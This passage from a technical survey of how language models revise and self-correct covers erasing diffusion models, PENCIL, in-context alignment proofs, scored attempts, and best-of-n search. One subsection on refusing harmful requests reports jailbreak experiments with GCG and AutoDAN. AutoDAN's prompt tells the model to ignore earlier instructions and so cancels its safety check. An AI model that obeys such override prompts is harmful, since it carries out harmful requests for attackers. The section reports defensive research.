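Yang and colleagues tested blanking and refilling on Sudoku, where a wrong digit may cause no visible conflict until much later. Their model, with 1.2 million weights, solved 99.28% of the test puzzles after training on only 100 puzzles. The best autoregressive model in the comparison, with 42 million weights, solved 87.18%, and the best standard masked diffusion model, with 6 million, solved 89.49%. Neither could erase, and each was trained on 1.8 million puzzles.

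These numbers exaggerate the effect of erasing, because the models learned from different kinds of data. Yang and colleagues ran a conventional Sudoku solver on their 100 puzzles and recorded everything it did. When the solver had to guess, the record marked the guessed cell as the start of a branch and gave the same label to the cells filled in after it. When a cell had no possible digit left, the record marked the contradiction, blanked the cells of that branch and stored the failed digit. Each puzzle produced about 25,000 training examples, each showing one state of the grid and the correct next operation, so the model learned from about 2.5 million steps of a complete search procedure.

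Yang and colleagues took the scores of the other models from an earlier study, in which the training data also made a large difference. The autoregressive model that solved 87.18% of the puzzles had learned an order in which to fill the cells, while the same model without that order solved 9.73%. The standard diffusion model's score also depended heavily on the rule for choosing the next cell, rising from 6.88% with the plain rule to 89.49% when the model filled the cells where its first choice was furthest ahead of its second. The Sudoku comparison does not include a fair test of erasing, which would require an autoregressive model trained on the same solver records with the failed branches left in the text.

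Deletion also worked well on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. Yang and colleagues taught a network of about 200 weights to look at the first two digits and delete any 0s, or delete both digits if they were both 1s. Repeating this leaves a single 1 if the number of 1s was odd. After training on four examples of two digits each, the network was right at every length tested. It was built to handle at most three tokens at a time, so a longer string only meant repeating the same small operation. The experiment shows how much easier a problem can become when a model can delete what it has dealt with, but here too the researchers supplied the method, so the network did not have to discover it.

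### Working from a list of edits

The comparison on graphs is fairer. The model receives a graph with one-way connections and must remove as few of them as possible so that no route leads from point s to point t. A standard algorithm finds a route, reverses the connections along it, and repeats until no route is left. Yang and colleagues trained an any-process model and an autoregressive model of the same size on this procedure, each on 100,000 graphs. The any-process model changed the graph directly, while the autoregressive model listed the operation, position and new token for each edit.

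| Points in the graph | Autoregressive model, writing edits | Any-process model, rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.32% | 100% |
| 5 | 43.04% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 100% |
| 10 | not reported | 99.92% |

A possible theoretical explanation is that the autoregressive model, to choose its next edit, has to work out what the graph looks like after all the previous ones. Insertions and deletions shift every token after them, so the token now at position 50 may have started at position 43. Yang and colleagues proved that no Transformer of fixed depth can always reconstruct the current text from a list of edits in a single pass. Their proof assumes that TC0 is smaller than NC1. It also relies on the conjecture that following one item through a series of insertions and deletions is NC1-hard.

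Both the theorem and the experiment depend on the autoregressive model writing only edits. If it wrote out the whole graph again after every few edits, it would have a recent copy to read from. Yang and colleagues mention this possibility but consider such training texts contrived. However, a correction loop normally already does this, since it produces a complete new attempt in every round. Their result is a stronger argument against loops in which a model only lists changes to a long document and never sees the changed version.

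Another of their theorems depends on a similar restriction. Consider strings made of symbols and their opposites, where neighbouring opposites cancel, and suppose a model must be able to write every string that cancels completely, and no others. A model that can insert text starts with an empty string and repeatedly inserts cancelling pairs at any position. A left-to-right model may stop only when everything it has written cancels. Checking this is NC1-hard, so a fixed-depth model will fail on long enough strings unless TC0 equals NC1. But the theorem applies only if the model writes nothing except the string itself, and a model with a chain of thought could work through the check in writing.

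### Random strings with an even number of ones

Circuits show more exactly how much memory erasing saves. *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2026) considers a circuit with d layers, at most w gates in each layer and N gates in total. A standard diffusion model can compute the circuit in d steps, one layer per step, but needs N positions because the result of every gate stays in the text. Each layer depends only on the one before it, so a model that can blank old results needs only 2w positions and a short counter. It writes the new layer into one half of the text, blanks the other half, and then swaps their roles. A model that can overwrite tokens directly needs only w positions and a counter. For a circuit of 1,000 layers with 100 gates each, the standard model needs 100,000 positions, the model that blanks needs 220, and the model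 that overwrites needs 110.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for a task that revision makes possible when the model has no spare positions. They chose writing a random string of n bits with an even number of 1s, where every such string is equally likely. A model that can overwrite its tokens needs two steps. For n = 4, it first draws three random bits and sets the fourth to 0, which might give 1, 1, 0, 0. In the second step, it keeps the first bit and replaces each of the others with 0 if it equals its left neighbour and 1 if it differs. Every comparison uses the old values, so the result is 1, 0, 1, 0.

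The result always has an even number of 1s. Each new bit after the first is the sum of two neighbouring old bits, counting 1 + 1 as 0. In the sum of all the new bits, every old bit therefore appears twice and cancels, except the last, which is 0. The three random bits have eight possible values, and each produces a different one of the eight strings of length four with an even number of 1s, so these strings are equally likely. A model that can only blank and refill needs a few more steps, but still a constant number.

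Without revision, the model cannot change a bit once it has written it. Bits that it fills in the same step are independent of each other, given the text before that step, so filling all four at once with random bits would produce an odd number of 1s half the time. The model therefore has to leave some blanks for later and fill them so that the total number of 1s is even. When one blank is left, the correct bit is the parity of all the others, which AC0 circuits cannot compute.

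The full proof must rule out schedules that leave several blanks until the end. Jiang and colleagues show that if a step left too few blanks, one could turn the model into an AC0 circuit that approximates parity more accurately than a known theorem allows. For long strings, at least √n of the n blanks must remain after the first step, at least the fourth root of n after the second, and so on. A long enough string therefore still has blanks after any constant number of steps.

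This separation assumes that the network is limited to AC0, as it is when its numbers have a constant number of bits, and that the text has exactly n positions. A network whose numbers have log n bits can compute parity easily by counting the 1s. It could draw all the bits but one at random and then choose the last to make the total even, without revising anything. If the text had n more positions, a model that cannot revise could write 1, 1, 0, 0 in the spare positions and 1, 0, 1, 0 in the answer, so revision is again a substitute for extra space.

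### One token, rewritten many times

*LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares masked diffusion models with *uniform* diffusion models, which have no blanks and can replace any token with any other at every step. Its two main theorems on expressiveness appear to show a clear advantage for rewriting. A masked model that takes about log n steps can solve only problems in TC0, while a uniform model can solve every problem in NC1 with a single-token workspace.

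The first theorem applies to models that divide the text into blocks of constant size and finish one block before starting the next. Each block has only a constant number of possible states, so log n steps allow only polynomially many histories. A circuit can check them all in parallel, as it can for a short chain of thought. The theorem does not contradict the result of Svete and Sabharwal because their model, which also takes log n steps, is not limited to constant-size blocks and fills many positions in each step.

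The proof of the second theorem uses the five cups again. David Barrington proved that every problem in NC1 can be written as a polynomially long list of instructions for rearranging five objects. Each instruction names one bit of the input and gives two rearrangements, one to apply if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. The final order gives the answer. The model can store the current order in one token, using a vocabulary with a symbol for each of the 120 orders. At each step it looks up the bit, works out the new order and overwrites the token. An autoregressive model would instead accumulate old orders, one for each instruction.

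Like many diffusion models, the network receives a vector at each step that indicates how far the process has got. In the proof, this vector contains the next instruction, so part of the program comes from outside the network. The cups example would not need this, because the list of swaps is the input and the network only needs to identify which swap is next.

The two theorems also allow the model that rewrites polynomially many steps, but the one that doesn't only about log n. A masked model with polynomially many steps and blanks can solve every problem in P, which includes all of NC1. The theorems therefore do not show that a model without revision is weaker when both have the same number of steps. Rewriting lets a model take polynomially many steps in a workspace of constant size.

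### Keeping a draft beside the answer

Zhou and colleagues trace a practical disadvantage of uniform diffusion models to how these models are trained. A masked model only has to learn what to write in a blank, because the timing of the changes does not depend on its predictions. A uniform model must also learn when a token should change, which adds a second term to the training loss. Their analysis predicts that this makes training less stable and leaves a larger error near the best solution.

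Their method, Lookahead Editing, is a compromise. The model keeps a draft of the coming text beside the answer and can rewrite any part of the draft. After a few rounds, it copies the tokens it is most confident about into the answer, where they can no longer be changed. To train the model to use a draft, Zhou and colleagues had an ordinary masked model write drafts for the training texts. These drafts contained both correct and incorrect tokens, so the new model had to learn which ones to rely on.

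They trained two models this way and compared them with masked models trained on the same data without drafts. The average score across eight tests of mathematics, science and programming rose from 45.4 to 56.8 for the model based on Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.8 to 68.5 for the one based on Qwen3-8B.

Repeated rewriting accounts for only part of this. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the larger model scored 74.4% with ordinary training, 81.7% with the new training but no additional rounds of rewriting before each commitment, and 84.1% with two additional rounds. Even without additional rounds, the model carried its draft from one commitment to the next and could change it there, so this result does not separate the effect of the new training from that of having a draft. The two additional rounds also cut the speed from 43 tokens per second to 14. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems,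 accuracy fell when the model rewrote its draft more than twice, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to wrong suggestions accumulating. None of the expressiveness theorems would predict this drop, since a suitable network could leave a good draft unchanged.

### Learning which tokens to leave alone

A trained model that can change any token may also replace correct tokens with wrong ones. Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* using PURL, a method that trains a masked diffusion model to jointly choose which blanks to fill, which existing tokens to reconsider, and what to write. During training, they replace some correct tokens with plausible wrong ones. The model learns to repair these and to predict the same token again where the existing one is correct.

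The second part of the training, which teaches the model to keep correct tokens, was essential. Zheng and colleagues trained small models to solve the GSM8K word problems by writing short programs. When the model filled eight blanks per step, it solved 44.05% of the problems and changed an average of 1.27 tokens per answer. A model trained without the second part changed 2.31 tokens per answer but solved only 7.51% of the problems.

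However, PURL's largest gain on this test came without revising any tokens. When the model filled one blank per step, it scored 54.97%, against 43.82% for the best competing method. Much of that gain seems to come from learning which blank to fill next, because the score was 42.17% when Zheng and colleagues left this out of the training. They measured the effect of revision separately by switching it on and off in the same trained model, with the same rule for filling blanks and the same number of forward passes. Revision raised accuracy by 6.0 to 10.6 percentage points.

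Revision also helped more when it started later. In another experiment on GSM8K, accuracy was 19.0% without revision, 26.5% when the model could revise at any time, 28.4% when it had to wait until 60% of the positions were filled, and 30.6% when it had to wait until 90% were. This is probably because the model can judge an early token better once the text that depends on it exists. In these programs, the lines that do the calculation mostly appeared late.

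### Erasing with an autoregressive model

An autoregressive model can also save memory if the program that runs it deletes text between forward passes. PENCIL, a method that Chenxiao Yang, Nathan Srebro, David McAllester and Zhiyuan Li introduced in 2025, does this with special markers. The model writes one marker before a piece of working, a second between the working and its result, and a third after the result. When the third marker appears, the program deletes the working and the markers but keeps the result. One piece of working may contain others, so the program can delete the working for a small calculation inside a larger one.

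This is enough to reduce memory use to about that of the original algorithm. Suppose a Turing machine runs for T steps on a tape of S cells. The model writes one token per machine step, as in an ordinary chain of thought. After about S steps, it writes out the current tape as a summary, and the program deletes everything before the summary except the instructions the model still needs. Each summary takes about S tokens and covers S steps, so the model writes about 2T tokens in all, while its context stays within a constant multiple of S. With a context of polynomial length, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, again with exponentially many steps if the algorithm needs them. It still writes one token per forward pass, so it does not gain the parallel speed of a diffusion model.

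In the experiments, a Transformer with 25 million weights and a context of 2,048 tokens solved 97% of puzzles in the hardest version of Einstein's puzzle that the team tried. The solver must use a list of clues to work out who lives in which of five houses. As with the Sudoku model, the training texts came from a search procedure and showed the model what to keep and discard.

The theorem about PENCIL assumes that every summary is exact. If a trained model miscopies one cell of the tape, PENCIL then deletes the text in which the model could have found the error. An ordinary chain of thought would still contain the correct earlier state, but its context would be longer.

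## How attention can learn from attempts that carry scores

The constructions so far use earlier text as working memory. Earlier attempts can also be evidence about the right answer if each one has a score. Given one attempt scored 0.9 and another scored 0.4, a model can make its next attempt more like the first and less like the second. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a Transformer with ordinary softmax attention can do this without changing its weights.

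Wang and colleagues treat self-correction as a form of *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. Such examples usually pair a question with its correct answer. Here, each example consists of a query, a response and a score (the reward), and all the responses may be wrong. The scores can come from external feedback or from the model itself.

### Moving an answer towards the better attempt

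The proof concerns a numerical task called linear regression. The query x is a vector of length one, and the right answer is W*x, where W* is an unknown matrix. The input contains several responses to the same query, each with a score, but not the right answer. The network must get closer to the right answer by comparing the scores.

Suppose the current answer is Wx, where W is a matrix that learning can adjust. For two responses, of which y₁ has the higher score, the Bradley-Terry model (a standard way to learn from preferences) gives the probability that y₁ beats y₂ as

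P = exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) / [exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) + exp(−‖Wx − y₂‖²)]

This is close to 1 when Wx is much nearer to y₁ than to y₂. The loss to minimise is −log P, or

L(W) = ‖Wx − y₁‖² + log[exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) + exp(−‖Wx − y₂‖²)]

Let β₁ = P and β₂ = 1 − P. These two weights measure how well each response fits the current answer, and the nearer response has the larger weight. The gradient of the loss is

∇L = 2(Wx − y₁)xᵀ − 2β₁(Wx − y₁)xᵀ − 2β₂(Wx − y₂)xᵀ = −2(y₁ − β₁y₁ − β₂y₂)xᵀ

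The terms in Wx cancel because β₁ and β₂ sum to one. Gradient descent then subtracts η times the gradient from W, where η is the step size. Since x has length one, this moves the answer by 2η(y₁ − β₁y₁ − β₂y₂), towards the better response and away from the weighted average of both.

For example, let x = 1, W = 0 and η = 0.1, and let the responses be 1 (the better one) and −1. They are equally far from the current answer, 0, so each has weight ½ and their average is 0. The gradient is −2, and W moves from 0 to 0.2. The probability the model assigns to the correct ranking rises from 50% to 69%. If the two scores were swapped, W would move to −0.2.

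A lower ranking loss doesn't guarantee a better answer than the attempts already in the input. If the right answer is 1, copying the better response would give exactly 1, while the gradient step reaches only 0.2. More steps help at first, but with these two responses the loss simplifies to log(1 + e^(−4W)), which keeps falling as W grows, so the answer passes 1 after about 35 steps and continues slowly upwards. A ranking of two attempts shows which way to move the answer but not where to stop. Poor responses on all sides of a good one would make the answer settle, because they push it in opposite directions.

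### Two heads for one step

A Transformer cannot change its weights during a forward pass, so it has to carry out the step another way. Wang and colleagues use a method from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which changes the data instead of W. Only the differences between the answer and the responses affect the loss. Raising the answer from 0 to 0.2 therefore has the same effect as keeping it at 0 and lowering both responses by 0.2, to 0.8 and −1.2. In general, the layer must replace each response yᵢ by

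yᵢ − 2ηy₁ + 2η(β₁y₁ + β₂y₂)

Attention can compute the two added terms with two *heads*, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel in one layer. The first head finds the better response. Its attention scores are the rewards multiplied by a large constant, so softmax puts nearly all the weight on the response with the highest reward. With rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 and a constant of 20, the better response gets 99.995% of the weight. The second head uses −‖Wx − yⱼ‖² as its attention scores, so its softmax weights are exactly β₁ and β₂, and its output is the average by fit. The layer multiplies the first output by −2η and the second by 2η, then adds both to every response.

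To produce an answer, von Oswald and colleagues' method uses an extra position that starts at −Wx and receives the same shift as the responses. Multiplying the result by −1 gives the new answer. In the example, this position goes from 0 to −0.2, and the sign change gives 0.2. Wang and colleagues start the extra position at +Wx instead, which gives the right result after the sign change only if the initial W is zero.

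The theorem is stated for a single attention layer, but the proof also needs earlier layers to compute or approximate the distances, because an attention score is a product of a query and a key and cannot produce the squared length of a response. Attention also selects the better response exactly only in the limit of an infinitely large constant. With rewards of 0.90 and 0.89 and a constant of 20, the better response gets only 55% of the weight.

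### More than two attempts

For N responses, Wang and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. One chooses the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. This takes N − 1 choices, and each contributes a term of the same form as before. If y₍ₖ₎ is the response with the k-th highest score, the answer moves by

2η Σₖ (y₍ₖ₎ − Σⱼ βⱼᵏ y₍ⱼ₎), with k from 1 to N − 1 and j from k to N

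where the weights βⱼᵏ compare only the responses that remain at the k-th choice.

Suppose the example has a third response, 0, ranked between 1 and −1. For the first choice, the average by fit is 0, so the term is 1. The second choice is between 0 and −1, which have weights 0.73 and 0.27 and average −0.27, so the term is 0.27. The answer moves to 2 × 0.1 × 1.27, or about 0.254.

The construction uses one Transformer block (an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately) for each choice. Two heads compute the term as before, and a third copies the highest score to every position. Each position subtracts the highest score from its own, and the feed-forward layer uses the result to identify the top response. It then lowers that response's score by a huge amount and moves a working copy of the response far away from the current answer, so the next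 block ignores it and finds the second-best response. After N − 1 blocks, the network has completed one gradient step.

The masking relies on a tiny difference: softmax never puts all its weight on one position, so the copied score is slightly below the true maximum, and the feed-forward layer uses this difference to detect the top response. Wang and colleagues' proof sets one weight by dividing by the difference, which depends on the scores in the input, but an expressiveness result requires weights that work for every input. Restricting the scores to a limited range with a minimum gap between them would probably repair the proof, but the network would then have to use enormous numbers.

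#### Whether depth must grow with the number of attempts

Wang and colleagues suggest that the N − 1 blocks may help explain why depth matters in language models, and mention that Llama 2 has 32 layers in its 7-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 70-billion-parameter version. However, their theorem shows only that N − 1 blocks are enough, not that fewer would fail. They mention that a single layer with N heads could also select every response if someone chose a threshold for each head by hand, but they set this option aside because the thresholds would not adapt to new scores.

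Earlier theoretical results suggest that constant depth is enough. A response's rank is one more than the number of responses with higher scores, so a network can find all the ranks at once by comparing every pair and counting. Comparing, counting, and approximating the exponentials and divisions in the gradient are all possible in TC0. Some constant-depth network should therefore be able to approximate the gradient step closely for any number of attempts, by Merrill and Sabharwal's result on blank tokens.

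### Tests on the regression task

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to see whether they would learn the task. For each problem they drew a random query with five entries and a random matrix, then made 20 responses by mixing the right answer with random wrong ones. A response with score 0.8 was 80% right answer and 20% wrong answer. Their standard network used the GPT-2 design, with 20 layers and three heads per layer. They trained it from scratch on the ranking loss and compared its error with that of 50 steps of ordinary gradient descent on the same loss. Gradient descent had lower error with few examples, but the Transformer had slightly lower error at around 14 examples.

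| Change | Effect on the Transformer |
|---|---|
| Random scores in place of true ones | The error grew as the share of random scores rose |
| Fewer layers | Five layers did much worse, and there was little gain beyond 15 |
| Linear attention, without softmax | The network could hardly solve the task |
| Different number of heads | One head did poorly, while three, four and six did about equally well |
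| No feed-forward layers | The network could not learn the task |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the results match their theory well, particularly the need for three heads. But each head had the same width, so the one-headed network was only a third as wide as the standard one. The results on depth fit the theory less well. For 14 responses, the construction needs 13 blocks per gradient step, or 650 blocks for 50 steps, yet a 20-layer network did slightly better than those 50 steps. The trained network must have found a shorter method. The experiment shows that training can produce a network that learns from scored attempts, but not whether that network uses the two heads of the proof.

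Wang and colleagues also do not compare their network with the obvious alternative of copying the highest-scored response. Because each score gives the exact share of the right answer, copying the best of about 20 responses would leave an average squared error of only about 1% of the right answer's squared length.

The evidence for the original regression construction is stronger. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on examples with correct answers. The trained layer matched one step of gradient descent in its errors, its individual predictions, and how those predictions changed with the query.

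### From regression to language

The theorem relies on answers being numbers that can be averaged. The midpoint between 70 and 90 is 80, but two computer programs have no obvious midpoint, and changing a bad proof partway into a better one may produce a proof worse than either. A language model could average internal vectors that represent the answers, but the theorem does not show that this would improve the text.

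All the attempts in the theorem also answer the same query, so learning W only means moving the answer Wx. Wang and colleagues sketch an extension to several queries, but in the part they spell out, each response attends to the best response to its own query. Another extension covers autoregressive attention, where each attempt can attend only to earlier attempts.

A more serious limit for intrinsic self-correction is that the theorem takes the scores as part of the input. Wang and colleagues apply it to a model that scores itself, but it does not cover how the model would work out those scores. It also takes the attempts as given and covers only a single revision, not a series in which each revision becomes the next attempt. A later theorem, in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), covers a series of attempts in which scores guide a choice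 among whole methods.

It is also doubtful that language models learn in context by gradient descent at all. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the supporting experiments trained networks on lists of examples, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. They also point out that the weight matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction consist almost entirely of zeros, unlike those of real models. Their main argument is that a gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's output changed considerably when they showed it eight examples in ten different orders. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

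More recent work makes a weaker claim about more realistic networks. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, build on a result that context affects a Transformer block in the same way as a change in the weights of its feed-forward layer. They extend this result to every position, to later blocks and to blocks with normalisation, and test it on linear regression. The change isn't necessarily an improvement, since a misleading critique is also equivalent to a change in weights.

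### Checking as Context

Wang and colleagues tested self-correction in language models with a procedure they call Checking as Context. The model answers a question, reviews its answer, and then answers again with the review in its context. They used Vicuna-7b and Llama2-7b-chat, two small models from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The first test used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a taxi with an app, and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The options are the grandson, the grandfather and "unknown". The right answer is "unknown" because the description doesn't say who it was, but other versions of the question add a sentence that does. Self-correction improved the scores of both Vicuna and Llama 2 in most categories of bias. An exception was physical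 appearance, where Llama 2 did slightly worse. Vicuna also tended to improve more in categories where it judged its own answers more accurately.

The prompt may account for part of the improvement. In an example from Wang and colleagues' paper, the review request includes an instruction to be cautious if the question lacks specific context, which nearly reveals the answer to every ambiguous question.

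They also gave Vicuna a critic with access to the right answers, then replaced a growing share of its verdicts with false ones. Accuracy fell almost linearly, so the content of the feedback clearly mattered. Up to three rounds of correction helped with the true critic, but results got worse after about one round when the model criticized itself. Because each question had only three options, a model could also benefit from the true critic by eliminating wrong answers, as in the CommonSenseQA test, without any gradient step.

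Model size mattered too. The 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5 could not correct itself even with the true critic. Wang and colleagues link this to the depth their theory requires, though small models are also worse at following instructions. The paper gives no error bars for any of these experiments.

#### Refusing harmful requests

The second test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. An attack called GCG succeeded against Vicuna 95% of the time without a defence and 2% of the time with Checking as Context. Against another attack, AutoDAN, the success rate fell only from 91% to 88%, although the models' checks were right nearly every time. Wang and colleagues argue that repeating AutoDAN's prompt after the check cancels the check's effect, because the prompt tells the model to ignore earlier instructions. When they asked the model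 to refine its answer instead of repeating the prompt, the rate fell to 29%. Accurate feedback evidently isn't enough if something else in the context keeps the model from acting on it.

A third version placed stored attempts and checks from other harmful requests before the new request, and it also cut GCG's success rate to 2%. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, however, the stored answers are all refusals, yet the checks after them mark the responses as harmful. As scores, these checks would count against refusing. The model probably imitated the refusals or reacted to the repeated talk of harm, and neither is the mechanism in the theorem.

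### Whether newer models use the scores

Two later studies tested directly whether language models learn from scores in their context, and reached opposite conclusions. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed a model all its earlier attempts with numerical scores and asked it either to try something different or to improve on the best ones. On the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4.1 scored each step of its own attempts from 0 to 3 and solved 90% of the puzzles within 50 attempts. Independent sampling solved 49%, and Self-Refine, which uses written comments instead of scores, solved 47%.

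These figures count a puzzle as solved if any attempt so far was right, so they measure how well the model searched, not how well it could choose which answer to submit. Results were worse when Song and colleagues set all the scores to zero, or removed the scores and asked only for different answers. They also examined 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B and found 597 whose attention varied with a response's score. Some attended more to high-scoring responses and others to low-scoring ones. This resembles the head in the proof that finds the best response, but a correlation does not establish that the model uses these heads to improve its answers.

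Setting every score to zero also tells the model that every attempt failed, so it is a different test from giving it wrong scores. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen-3.5-9B its earlier attempts at programming problems and simulated science tasks, changing only whether the scores were true, random, reversed or missing. In all four cases, the model did better than when it saw no earlier attempts, by similar amounts. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with reversed scores than with true ones. In the two-response example, by contrast, reversing the scores moves the answer in the opposite direction.

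Kwon and colleagues then compared six models on 60 programming problems each, with the same five earlier attempts in every condition. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did no better than when it answered from scratch. In 133, the model improved, but random or reversed scores worked at least as well as true ones. True scores did best in only 14. Ties counted against true scores, so the 133 may include problems that the model solved equally well in every condition.

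They also found that showing Qwen-3.5-9B an attempt made it more likely to write the same program again, even if the attempt was the worst in the list. Scores changed this likelihood in the expected direction, but their largest effect was only about 14% of the effect of showing the worst attempt. An attempt's position mattered more than its score. The model repeated its best attempt 3.0% of the time with true scores, and 13.2% of the time when that attempt came last. Wang and colleagues' main construction would give the same result for any order of the attempts.

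The two studies differ in models, tasks and instructions, so both may be right about what they measured. Song and colleagues used scores for individual steps in the Game of 24, while Kwon and colleagues used one score for each program. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters, and larger models may make better use of scores. But their result means we cannot infer from Wang and colleagues' theorem that a model has learned from scores just because it improves after reading its scored attempts.

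### What a single number leaves out

The gradient step uses only the order of the scores, so rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 have the same effect as rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. Comparisons would therefore work as well as scores. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) studies Transformers that learn in context from comparisons alone, either between whole sequences of actions or at each decision.

Neither a score nor a comparison of whole answers identifies the mistake. If a model answers 70 to the sum 17 + 25 + 38, it can't tell from a score of zero that the carry was wrong. In Wang and colleagues' BBQ tests, written criticism worked much better than a number, and a written analysis followed by a verdict worked best.

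In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found a similar difference in training. Their method teaches a model to answer without feedback as it would have answered with it. When a separate critic model wrote feedback that followed the model's reasoning step by step, results were 5.27 percentage points better than when the model was shown a reference solution. They were also 16.11 points better than with reinforcement learning using a right-or-wrong score, though that comparison changes the training method as well as the feedback. The step-by-step feedback changed the model's predictions mainly where its reasoning had failed and left the correct parts alone.

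## How a verifier's scores let one model switch between methods

A model can also use scores to switch methods, not just to decide how far to adjust an answer. Suppose it has to solve a partial differential equation, such as one that describes how heat spreads through a metal plate. One numerical method may solve the equation accurately while another fails badly, and it is often hard to know beforehand which will work. Given the error of its first solution, the model can use a different method for its second.

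This is the leading example in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, which Baihe Huang, Shanda Li and colleagues published in June 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They prove that a single Transformer can carry out such a search. Unlike gradient steps on scored attempts, this search also works for answers that cannot be averaged, such as programs. They first analyse two simpler strategies that use independent attempts, which provide a baseline for judging what correction adds.

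### Voting and picking the best

In *majority voting*, also called self-consistency, a user takes the most frequent of many sampled answers. In *best-of-n*, a verifier scores n samples and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The number of samples each strategy needs depends on D, the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. If the right answer is 80, and a model answers 80 in 45% of samples, 70 in 35%, and something else in the rest, D is 0.1.

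We can analyze voting by scoring each sample +1 if it gives the right answer, −1 if it gives the runner-up, and 0 otherwise. After n samples the total is about nD, but chance moves it up or down by an amount that grows like √n, so the right answer is reliably ahead only when n is well above 1/D². Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers, shows that the probability that the right answer is not ahead of the runner-up is at most e^(−nD²/2). Setting this bound equal to an acceptable failure rate δ gives n = 2 ln(1/δ)/D², the number in the theorem. With D = 0.1 and a failure rate of 5%, that is about 600 samples.

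Best-of-n succeeds if the right answer appears at least once, provided the verifier always scores it highest. The right answer has a probability of at least D, so n samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − D)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−nD). The theorem states a bound of 2 ln(1/δ)/D, or about 60 samples in the example, though by this calculation half as many would be enough. Baihe Huang and colleagues also prove that neither strategy's rate can be improved in general. Each strategy has hard cases where sampling at its own rate, 1/D² or 1/D up to a constant factor, still leaves a probability of failure that does not shrink.

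These hard cases differ between the two strategies, so the ratio of 600 to 60 is a poor guide to any particular question. The following table shows how many samples give a 95% chance of success. D is 0.1 in the first two rows and negative in the third.

| How often the model gives each answer | Majority voting | Best-of-n with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer 55%, a single wrong answer 45% | About 270 | 4 |
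| Right answer 10%, wrong answers all different | 46 | 29 |
| Right answer 30%, one wrong answer 50% | No number is enough | 9 |

In the first case, the right answer appears almost at once, but the vote is close. In the second, the right answer is rare, but no wrong answer is nearly as common, so voting needs fewer than twice as many samples as best-of-n. In the third, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. The theorem on voting excludes this case by assuming that D is positive. Best-of-n doesn't need that assumption because it depends only on how often the right answer appears. If several wrong answers are about equally common, the right answer has to get more votes than each of them, and the safe number of votes also grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

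The comparison favors best-of-n because its verifier never makes a mistake, while voting uses no verifier. With real verifiers, most of the advantage can disappear. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025) reports that best-of-n with external reward models (networks trained to score answers) hardly improved on majority voting. It suggests this happened because further training had changed the models' answers, so they no longer resembled the ones the reward models had learned to judge. Models that judge their own samples also lose much of the advantage. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini had a right answer among its eight samples on 54.7% of 86 competition problems, but selected a right answer on only 41.9%.

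Some guarantees don't require a perfect verifier. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* analyses a knockout tournament in which the model compares candidate solutions two at a time. The model must have a nonzero chance of producing a right solution and must do better than chance when comparing a right solution with a wrong one. If one of eight candidates is right and each comparison favours it 60% of the time, it has only a 22% chance of winning all three of its matches with one comparison per match. If the majority of 101 independent comparisons decides each match, that chance rises to about 94%. More comparisons can make up for the model's unreliable judgement, but only on questions where it favours right solutions more often than wrong ones.

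### Nine networks in one

The theorem about correction starts with K Transformers, called *experts*, each of which answers questions by its own method. Another Transformer selects which expert to use next. This is a *bandit problem*, like that of a gambler who faces K slot machines with unknown payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Here, playing a machine means using an expert to answer the question, and the payout is the verifier's score.

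Baihe Huang and colleagues merge all these networks into one. With eight experts there are nine networks, and the vector at each token has a separate section for each. A layer of the merged network runs the corresponding layers of all nine side by side, each on its own section. If the K experts use vectors of d entries, the merged network needs vectors of a constant times K × d entries, plus about log N more, where N is the maximum text length. The number of layers grows only by a constant, however many experts there are.

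The merged network then works in rounds:

1. It writes a token that names an expert, which it chooses from the names and scores already in the text.
2. That expert writes a response to the question, one token at a time.
3. The verifier scores the response.
4. The surrounding program adds the score to the text, and the next round begins.

For the differential equation, the first token might select expert 6, which uses a spectral method (one that builds the solution out of waves). The verifier returns the negative of the solution's error, so a smaller error gives a higher score. If the error is large, the bandit network may next select the expert that uses the finite element method, which divides the plate into small pieces. The response in round T, the last round, is the final answer.

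#### Silencing the other eight

All nine networks run in every forward pass, but only one may influence the next token. The construction ensures this with *attention sinks*, which are positions whose value vector is zero. When a head should have no effect, it attends only to a sink and so adds nothing to the result.

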